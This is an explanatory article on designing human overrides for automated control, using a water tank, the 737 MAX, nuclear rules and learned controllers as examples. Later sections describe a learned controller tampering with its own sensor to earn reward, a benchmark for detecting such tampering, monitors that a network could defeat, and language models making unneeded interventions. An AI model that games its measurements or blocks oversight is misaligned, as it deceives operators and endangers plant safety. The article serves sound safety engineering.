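If the program controlling a tank's inlet valve freezes, it may keep ordering the valve to stay half open, and that order doesn't show that the program has stopped working. If a command to close always overrides a command to open, the supervisor can close the valve without first proving that the program has failed.

This rule works only if one state is always safe. If the tank also supplied a building's sprinklers, closing the inlet during a fire could be more dangerous than letting the tank overflow. The NRC recognises that some components have more than one safe state and asks reviewers to check that the priority scheme covers them all. Its 2024 guidance puts safety and protection functions ahead of all other functions when systems share equipment.

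The manual and automatic commands both pass through the priority module, so if it fails, neither might reach the equipment. That is a reason to keep the module simple enough to test thoroughly.

### The 737 MAX: overpowering and disconnecting

An override can disconnect the controller, so that its commands no longer reach the equipment, or leave it connected and let the person overpower it. Pilots tried both in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

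The MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor for the angle on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which most of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed, did not have.

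On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic movement of the stabiliser, but it did not stop MCAS.

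Another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, turned the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit, and completed the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the cutout switches, on 10 March 2019, after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both the automatic commands and the pilots' own electric switches, whereas the previous model of 737 had one switch that cut off only the automatic commands. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was flying faster than its operating limit, so the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn.

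About two and a half minutes later, the crew apparently switched the electric motor back on. They made two brief corrections, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the engines and the electric trim. On either view, the crew needed the backup at speeds outside the range in which it worked. The tank's handwheel could have a similar limit, and testing it with the supply pump off would not show whether a person can close it against full pressure.

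The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after changes that made the automation easier to overpower. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. The disagreement alert now works on every aircraft. As with the tank's two gauges, two sensors are enough because the pilots can fly safely without MCAS.

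A US law of December 2022 went further by requiring a third value for the angle, calculated from other measurements, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Existing aircraft must have both within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, a longer version. The FAA had not certified it by the start of 2026, so the deadline cannot fall before 2029.

### Handing control back

Suppose the tank's supervisor has shut the inlet with the panel switch and a technician has cleared the outlet. Before returning the switch to automatic, the supervisor should check that the repaired reading matches the second gauge and changes with the water level. Otherwise, the valve could go back to a controller that still reads 2.00 m.

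Even a repaired controller can cause trouble when it takes over again. Many controllers add up past errors in order to remove small, lasting ones. Suppose this one opens the valve by an extra 0.01 percentage points every second for each centimetre that the level is below target. If the supervisor holds the inlet shut for ten minutes with the water 10 cm too low, the controller builds up a correction of:

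0.01 × 10 × 600 = 60 percentage points.

If a controller keeps adding up errors while the supervisor operates a valve by hand, the accumulated correction, added to the valve's usual half-open setting, could throw the valve fully open when the supervisor switches back to automatic. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the controller stops adding up errors during manual control and takes the valve's real position as its new starting point. The controller needs a signal that someone else is moving the valve, which a handwheel with no position sensor would not provide.

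People also forget to hand control back. Leveson says a common maintenance error is failing to return equipment, such as a safety interlock, to its working state, because a step with no obvious connection to the repair is easy to forget. She recommends building the step into the task instead of telling people to be careful. On the tank, the panel switch could require a key that also opens the cabinet where the technician signs off the repair. A light should show who has control, and a reminder should sound every half hour during manual control. Returning control automatically after a fixed time would be worse, because the controller might take over while its reading was still wrong.

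### How nuclear plants arrange manual control

Nuclear rules combine these decisions into one design. "Manual initiation" means starting by hand an action that a protection system would otherwise start automatically, such as shutting down the reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a guide on it in 1973, applying a standard that required operators to be able to start every protective action themselves. The NRC proposed a revision in its draft *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008) and, according to an NRC notice (2010), issued the final version that year. The draft builds on IEEE 603, the standard for nuclear safety systems. The table applies the draft's main points to the tank.

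| Nuclear requirement in the draft | Equivalent for the tank |
|---|---|
| One control starts everything the automatic system would start, in the right order | A "stop filling" button closes the inlet valve and stops the supply pump |
| Operators can also work each pump and valve separately | The valve and the pump each have their own switch |
| The manual and automatic paths share as little as possible, preferably only the final equipment | The button and the protection system share only the valve, the pump and the devices that switch them |
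| No single failure prevents the action | A second valve can close the inlet if the first one jams |
| Operators can see the relevant readings from the controls | The second gauge's meter is beside the button |
| Once started, the action runs to completion | The valve closes fully even if the supervisor lets go of the button |

Like the separate displays, the manual controls can be digital if they are simple and differ in design from the main system. Nuclear Automation Engineering points out that faults soon become obvious in a control that operators use often. An emergency button that nobody presses for years needs proof tests to reveal them.

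As an exception to the last requirement in the table, the draft lets operators interrupt a protective action when a procedure calls for it, for example after they have verified that the action started by mistake. IEEE 603 also requires a deliberate operator action to return the safety systems to normal, so control does not pass back unnoticed.

These rules may change. The NRC has proposed adopting a newer edition of IEEE 603. In September 2026, it also proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules for existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

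For actions that operators must perform by hand, the 2008 draft normally expects them to have 30 minutes to analyse the problem and respond, unless the plant can justify less. The tank's supervisor has less than seven. To allow 30 minutes with the same pipes and water level, the tank would need a floor area of:

0.05 × 1,800 ÷ 2 = 45 square metres, instead of 10.

### The tank's time budget

Without a larger tank, the designer has to show that the supervisor can finish within 400 seconds. The table gives an assumed time for each step when the supervisor walks to the handwheel. The last column shows what happens if confirming the fault takes twice as long.

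| Step | Time | Finished after | Water level by then | Finished after, with slow confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison alarm sounds | 28 seconds | 28 seconds | 2.14 m | 28 seconds |
| The supervisor notices it | 60 seconds | 88 seconds | 2.44 m | 88 seconds |
| The supervisor confirms the fault | 120 seconds | 208 seconds | 3.04 m | 328 seconds |
| The supervisor reaches the valve | 90 seconds | 298 seconds | 3.49 m | 418 seconds |
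| The valve closes | 45 seconds | 343 seconds | 3.60 m | 463 seconds |

The level in the last row assumes that the flow falls evenly as the valve closes. The supervisor finishes with 57 seconds to spare. With slow confirmation, the tank is already overflowing when the supervisor reaches the valve, and about 2,000 litres spill before the valve closes.

The 57 seconds are less comfortable than they look, because the times in the table are averages. Suppose noticing the alarm and reaching the valve each vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, confirming with one of 40 and closing with one of 5. If the steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is:

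√(20² + 40² + 20² + 5²) ≈ 49 seconds.

If the total follows a bell-shaped curve, the supervisor would be too late about one time in eight. In its 2020 draft guidance, the NRC asked only for enough time to determine that manual action was needed. Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that there must also be enough margin between the time available and the time needed to carry out the action. The NRC now expects a plant to show that its operators can perform the action reliably and in time. For the tank, that means timing actual supervisors on the route to the valve.

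A panel switch would save most of the walking time. If the supervisor can reach it in 5 seconds, the average total time falls from 343 seconds to 258. Even with slow confirmation, the total would then be 378 seconds, which is just in time.

An even larger saving comes from closing the inlet first and confirming the fault afterwards. With the panel switch, the valve would be shut after:

28 + 60 + 5 + 45 = 138 seconds.

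If the alarm turns out to be false, the supervisor can reopen the valve. During two minutes of checking, the outlet would lower the water by about 60 cm, which does no harm in this tank. This fits Leveson's advice to make errors observable and reversible before they cause damage. The same plan would be bad if each closure halted a factory, because the comparison alarm can give a false alarm every 20 days.

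### Who should have the final say

An override also lets people overrule automation that is working correctly. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the core. The tank's comparing device gives hundreds of false alarms for every jammed gauge, so a supervisor who took control at every alarm would nearly always be overruling a controller that was right.

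This is a good argument for a protection system that overrules both the person and the controller, because fatigue, forgotten training and the temptation to explain away a high reading don't affect it. The tank's protection system would close the inlet at 3.5 m whatever either of them had ordered, at about the time the supervisor in the time budget reaches the handwheel. Similarly, according to the NRC's (2012) summary of IEEE 603, individual manual controls must not defeat the safety system's ability to do its job despite a single failure.

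Leveson accepts that designers should prevent common errors, but warns that doing so must not stop people from intervening when the designers' assumptions prove wrong. Her example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software kept the pilots from activating the braking system until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. The designers had added this protection to keep pilots from accidentally deploying reverse thrust in flight, the presumed cause of an earlier crash. At Warsaw, the wheels slid on a film of water, and the software did not register the landing. By the time it allowed the pilots to brake, they could not avoid hitting a bank at the end of the runway.

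She adds that operators have prevented many accidents by improvising when equipment failed in ways nobody had planned for. Those successes are hard to weigh against the harm that overrides cause, because investigators seldom study a prevented accident as thoroughly as one that happens.

The two positions conflict less when applied to particular actions. Automatic protection should override people when the hazard develops too fast for a person to respond, the protective action is safe in every foreseeable situation, and someone can reverse it later. People need to be able to override the protection when the right action depends on circumstances the sensors cannot measure. Anyone should be able to start a protective action, since Leveson recommends that a single keystroke be enough to leave an unsafe state, but stopping one should take more effort. The table applies these rules to the tank.

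| Action | Who has the final say | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the inlet below 3.5 m | The supervisor, the controller or the protection system, whichever orders it first | Closing early does little harm |
| Closing the inlet at 3.5 m | The protection system | Little time is left |
| Reopening the inlet after an emergency closure | The supervisor, once two independent gauges agree that the level is safe | The cause may still be present |
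| Opening an emergency drain into the basement | The supervisor | The sensors cannot show whether anyone is down there |
| Holding the inlet open above 3.5 m | The supervisor, with a key and a second person's agreement | In a fire, the building may need the water more than a dry floor |

The last row is the hardest to justify. If the tank has no use in an emergency, the plant should omit the key, because it would only let someone cause an overflow. If the tank feeds the sprinklers, omitting the key repeats the mistake made at Warsaw. In that case, the plant should include a key that works only while someone holds it in position, so that nobody can leave the protection switched off after the fire.

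## Supervising controllers that learn or use language models

The tank's controller has so far followed a simple rule, which an engineer can read to find the number it uses for the level. Suppose the plant replaces it with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers until its results score well. The network uses every sensor reading on the tank to set the valve position. The supervisor still needs a separate measurement and a direct way to move the valve, but an error about the tank's state can now come from the network's training as well as from a fault.

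### What training changes

Leveson's advice to display the level the controller is using may be impossible to follow with a neural network, because the network need not represent the level as a single number. Engineers can train the network to output a level along with the valve position, but that level could be correct even if the valve position depends on something else.

For example, suppose the network was trained on a year of records in which the outlet never blocked. It could have learned to set the valve from the time of day and the recent inflow, with almost no weight on the float reading. It would perform well until the outlet blocked, and then hold the inlet half open although the float correctly showed the water rising. Even a dial wired to the controller's own float would reveal this error, because the float reading is correct and the error is in how the network uses it.

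A network can also become less accurate without any fault. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), where operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It warns that models may drift when they receive data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can affect them. If the plant fitted a wider outlet pipe, the old rule would still correct the level, but a network trained on data from the narrow pipe might not.

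Supervisors are unlikely to notice a change this slow during a shift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for drift over many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. On the tank, an engineer could plot the weekly difference between the level the network reports and the second gauge's reading, if the plant records that gauge independently of the network.

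Training also adds steps to tracing a display back to its sensor. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the hazard analysis method STPA to AI systems. It points out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, since people train and monitor it, and that it can cause a hazard while operating exactly as its training shaped it. An engineer who traces the tank's valve command back to the network therefore also has to find out what data the network was trained on and what its training rewarded.

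Language models add a different problem when they write what the supervisor reads. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the data-centre company Aligned was deploying a product called Prism across its sites. Prism uses readings from building and power systems to look for early irregularities and guide operators in ordinary language. It is read-only, so it cannot move equipment or block an operator's command.

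A read-only program can still mislead the supervisor. If the tank's summary reads "Level steady at 2.0 m, no action needed," the supervisor cannot tell whether the model copied one gauge's reading, left out a conflicting reading from another, or made the figure up. CISA warns that AI can fabricate plausible but false information, and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. An independent second gauge does not help a supervisor who reads only a summary that omits it. The screen should therefore display the summary alongside readings taken directly from the gauges.

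### Measurement tampering

Engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which they score its actions and adjust it towards those that scored well. The score has to come from something the training program can measure. For the tank, the program might deduct one point each second for every centimetre between the level reading and 2.00 m.

Suppose the float sits in a side chamber, and the network also operates the small valve that isolates the chamber for cleaning. Ripples normally keep the reading 1.5 cm from the target on average, which costs the network:

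1.5 × 3,600 = 5,400 points an hour.

If the network happens to close the chamber valve while the reading is 2.00 m, the reading stays there and the network loses no points. Training then reinforces this behavior, regardless of the tank's actual water level. This can happen without the network having any concept of deception.

Adding the second gauge to the score would help only until the network learned to affect that gauge too. The gauges could have separate makers, cables and power supplies and still fail together, because training would reward the network for holding both readings at 2.00 m. The designer should keep at least one level measurement out of the score and ensure the network cannot affect it. Removing the network's control of the chamber valve would also help and has almost no drawbacks.

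*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines measurement tampering as an AI system interfering with the sensors or data collection that measure its performance. It describes the problem as especially relevant to systems that act on the physical world, and says it might affect more capable systems.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four sets of text examples to test whether a program could detect such tampering. In one set, short pieces of code protect or steal a diamond from a simulated vault, and three measurements check the hardness, shine and description of what is inside. In one example the diamond is gone, but all three checks pass, for different reasons. A rock as hard as a diamond satisfies the hardness check, and the code has replaced the functions that report the shine and the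 description.

The detecting program had to tell real successes from faked ones when every measurement looked good. During training it had reliable answers only for simple examples without tampering, much as people can check an AI system's work only on tasks they understand. One method took a language model trained to predict the measurements and searched its internals for signs that distinguished cases where the measurements disagreed. It relied on the idea that a partly successful attempt at tampering leaves such a disagreement, like the residual between two gauges.

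The new methods beat simpler ones on three of the four sets, though none was perfect. The simpler methods did better on the fourth, where the task was to judge whether code was correct. That set also contained no failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues think made it less realistic.

These results concern only detection, because the researchers constructed the tampered examples and did not train a model to tamper. They also cite game-playing programs that found glitches by chance and exploited them for a higher score, which shows that training can reward the wrong thing. The fear is that a capable controller would learn to do the same to several sensors in a working plant. Neither of these works reports such a case.

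### Reasoning models in a simulated chemical plant

In its guidance, CISA expects plants to use language models mostly in business systems, away from the equipment. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, August 2026) tested them in a role much closer to the equipment. It examined whether language models that work through a problem in steps before answering could handle upsets in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The plant's reactor gives off heat and is unstable without control, and recycled material links it to the vessels downstream.

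Ordinary controllers kept operating the valves, which the model could not move directly. The model supervised these controllers and ran when a new alarm sounded, or every two hours. It read a summary of the plant, named a likely cause and chose one action. It could change any of nine targets, switch on extra control loops that engineers had already designed, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown.

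Each proposed action had to pass two checks:

1. A fixed check confirmed that the action was on the permitted list, within limits on its size and not too soon after the last one.
2. For changes to targets and control loops, a simulator ran the next six hours twice, with the action and without it. The check rejected the action if it would cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, bring a shutdown forward by more than six minutes, or reduce an already thin margin of pressure or temperature.

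After a rejection the model could revise its proposal once. If the revision failed too, the system did nothing.

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time. In 15 of the 39 runs the basic controllers were sufficient on their own, so the right response was to leave the plant as it was. He compared the models with a fuller set of conventional controls and with nine fixed alarm-response rules that had the same summary, permitted actions and checks as the models.

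| Supervisor | Runs without a shutdown, of 39 | Unneeded interventions, of 15 | Correct final diagnosis, of 39 | Average production, cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic controllers only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| None, full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine alarm-response rules | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
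| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The nine rules avoided shutdowns as well as the best models, and conventional control produced more than any model. The models were much better than the rules at finding the cause, which could help a human supervisor. But they were worse at leaving the plant alone, and intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action.

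In one of those runs, GLM-5.2 made five moves to counter a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and drained a vessel until the plant shut down. All three shutdowns under the models involved the same vessel, and every move the plant carried out had passed the checks. The simulator tested each action separately over six hours, but the problems developed from several actions over ten hours or more. Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort still completed all 39 runs with both checks switched off, so the study gives little evidence of how much protection the checks provide.

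The study provides even less evidence about false readings, because Alhazmi simulated no sensor or actuator faults. The simulator also started from the exact state of the plant and was given the disturbance. He chose this so that poor estimates could not explain any failure, and he notes that the models and the check depended on the same simulation. In a real plant, the check would have to start from a state estimated from sensor readings. On the tank, a check that started from the stuck 2.00 m reading and assumed a clear outlet would predict a steady level for six hours and approve taking no action.

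The model's response depended heavily on what the summary contained. At first the summary listed the target for the product's composition next to the measured value. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet-5 did nothing about a gap of 13.6 percentage points in all three runs. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two values (the residual) as a separate figure, the model acted every time and the gap shrank to 0.2 points. This suggests that designers should show a model the residual as well as the two values, just as they should for a person.

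Alhazmi proposes that if the plant stops following the predicted path, control should pass to an operator or to fixed logic that moves the plant to a safe, steady operating point. In a small pilot on four scenarios, DeepSeek-V4-Flash managed the plant the whole time when its simulator included the disturbance. When the simulator left it out, the model managed the plant 84.5 per cent of the time and an operator handoff covered the rest. A rule to stop unnecessary interventions, tried with the simulator that included the disturbance, cut the model's share to about 41 per cent. No human operators took part, so the pilot did not test how well they would manage the other 59 per cent after hours of watching.

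### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google introduced a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and operators vetted each recommendation before acting on it. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the result, a learned controller that ran real equipment.

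Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in Google's cloud. The networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against safety limits the operators had set. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules would then take over.

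This arrangement meets the need for direct control fairly well, because the local system can refuse a command from the cloud and run the cooling without it. It does less for separate sensing. Limits on commands catch extreme commands but miss a reasonable one based on a false reading. For example, a command to hold the tank's inlet half open would pass any sensible limit while the water rose. Gasparik and colleagues describe no separate measurements that operators could use to decide when to use the exit. Any protection that must act faster than the five-minute cycle also has to be local, and the tank would need such protection because its water could rise by 1.5 m in five minutes.

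Google reported that the savings grew from 12 to around 30 per cent over nine months, although it had restricted the system to a narrow operating range for safety. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that very large data centres later adopted comparable methods, but finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says that the industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of up to 40 per cent, and that reported savings are often hard to compare. Energy savings also do not show whether operators could notice a false reading in time.

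*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials that Luo and colleagues ran in two commercial buildings in 2022. Their learned controller recommended targets for the existing cooling controls and handed control back to them when it found no safe action. According to the survey, the safety limits hold only if the controller's prediction model is right. A controller with a wrong model might never detect that it has no safe action, and so never hand back control.

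### Takeover by a simple verified controller

Engineers can avoid relying on the learned controller's judgement by using a separate monitor that can override it. In this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture or, more generally, run-time assurance, the learned controller runs the process while the monitor checks whether the process stays in a safe region. If it leaves, the monitor switches the actuators to a simple, verified controller, which engineers have shown by proof or thorough analysis to keep the process within its limits from anywhere in that region.

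The edge of the region has to leave room for the takeover. On the tank, the simple controller closes the inlet. In the worst case the outlet is blocked and the network has opened the inlet fully, which doubles the usual inflow to 0.1 cubic metres a second. The valve takes 45 seconds to close from half open, so it takes 90 seconds from fully open. If the flow falls evenly, the water rises during that time by:

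(0.1 ÷ 2) × 90 ÷ 10 = 0.45 m.

Allowing another 10 cm for gauge error and 5 cm for delay, the monitor should switch at:

4.0 − 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 3.4 m.

If the outlet were blocked with the inlet half open as usual, the water would reach 3.4 m after 280 seconds. It would be about half a metre below the rim when the valve finished closing.

All of this, including the proof, assumes that the monitor receives the correct level. If the monitor uses the level that the network reports, and that stays at 2.00 m, the tank never appears to leave the safe region and the simple controller never takes over. Wiring the monitor directly to the network's float would catch a network that ignored the float, but not a jammed float. To catch that, the monitor and the simple controller need the second gauge. They also need to be wired downstream of the network's output, so that the network cannot block or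 reverse the takeover.

Control should not return to the network automatically, just as it should not after a manual override. Switching back at 3.39 m could make the two controllers alternate while the fault remained. Several takeovers in a month would suggest that the network had drifted.

A cautious boundary makes the learned controller less useful, a tradeoff Google accepted when it narrowed its system's range. Some hazards also can't be detected with a simple sensor. A car may need a learned model to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. A verified braking controller could instead use radar to measure the distance to an obstacle, but it would have less information about what was ahead and might brake unnecessarily.

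### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The agencies' guidance and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, both cover human oversight. The table compares them on the supervisor's two needs, independent sensing and manual override. It uses the text of Article 14 published in 2024.

| | Separate sensing | Direct control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partner agencies | Train staff to check AI output with alternative sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and with their own senses | Provide a way back to ordinary automation or manual control for any process that uses AI | Voluntary |
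| Article 14 | Enable overseers to monitor the system and detect anomalies | Enable overseers to disregard or override its output and to stop it in a safe state | Binding for high-risk systems, once it applies |

CISA's advice comes closer to meeting the need for separate sensing. CISA also suggests using alternative sensors or safety thresholds to bring in a person where AI is changing the control logic, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But the advice would allow a second level gauge whose reading passed through the same control program, and that gauge would not be independent. The US nuclear rule on separate displays is stricter on this point.

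CISA recommends that plants set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. It does not say where the manual command should enter the path to the equipment. A "manual" button on the tank's control screen would meet the recommendation as written but would not work if the program froze.

Article 14 does not mention a source of information outside the AI system. A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective without one, because nobody can detect a false level from a screen that repeats it. That argument would be stronger than a supplier's claim that a detailed screen fed by the tank's network lets the supervisor monitor it, but the designer should not have to wait for that dispute. *Keeping an Eye on AI* states more plainly that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have the control to do so. It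 warns that poor arrangements give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Stopping an AI system is also different from controlling the equipment. Barrett and colleagues quote an EU code of practice that defines loss of control as losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The tank's supervisor could shut down the network and leave a valve half open. Article 14's reference to a safe state implies that the stop button should close the inlet as well as halt the program. Barrett and colleagues also describe passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A stop button would not have helped the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who did much the same with an ordinary autopilot.

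Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The 2024 list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It would probably cover a network that protected a waterworks tank from overflowing, but might not cover one that only saved energy in a factory.

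The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards that suppliers could follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A plant that buys a learned controller before the others are published will have to write its own requirements. CISA recommends that contracts state when the operator can disable AI features. The tank's owner could also require the supplier to leave the second gauge's readings out of the score used to train the network, and to make sure the panel switch works when the network is off.
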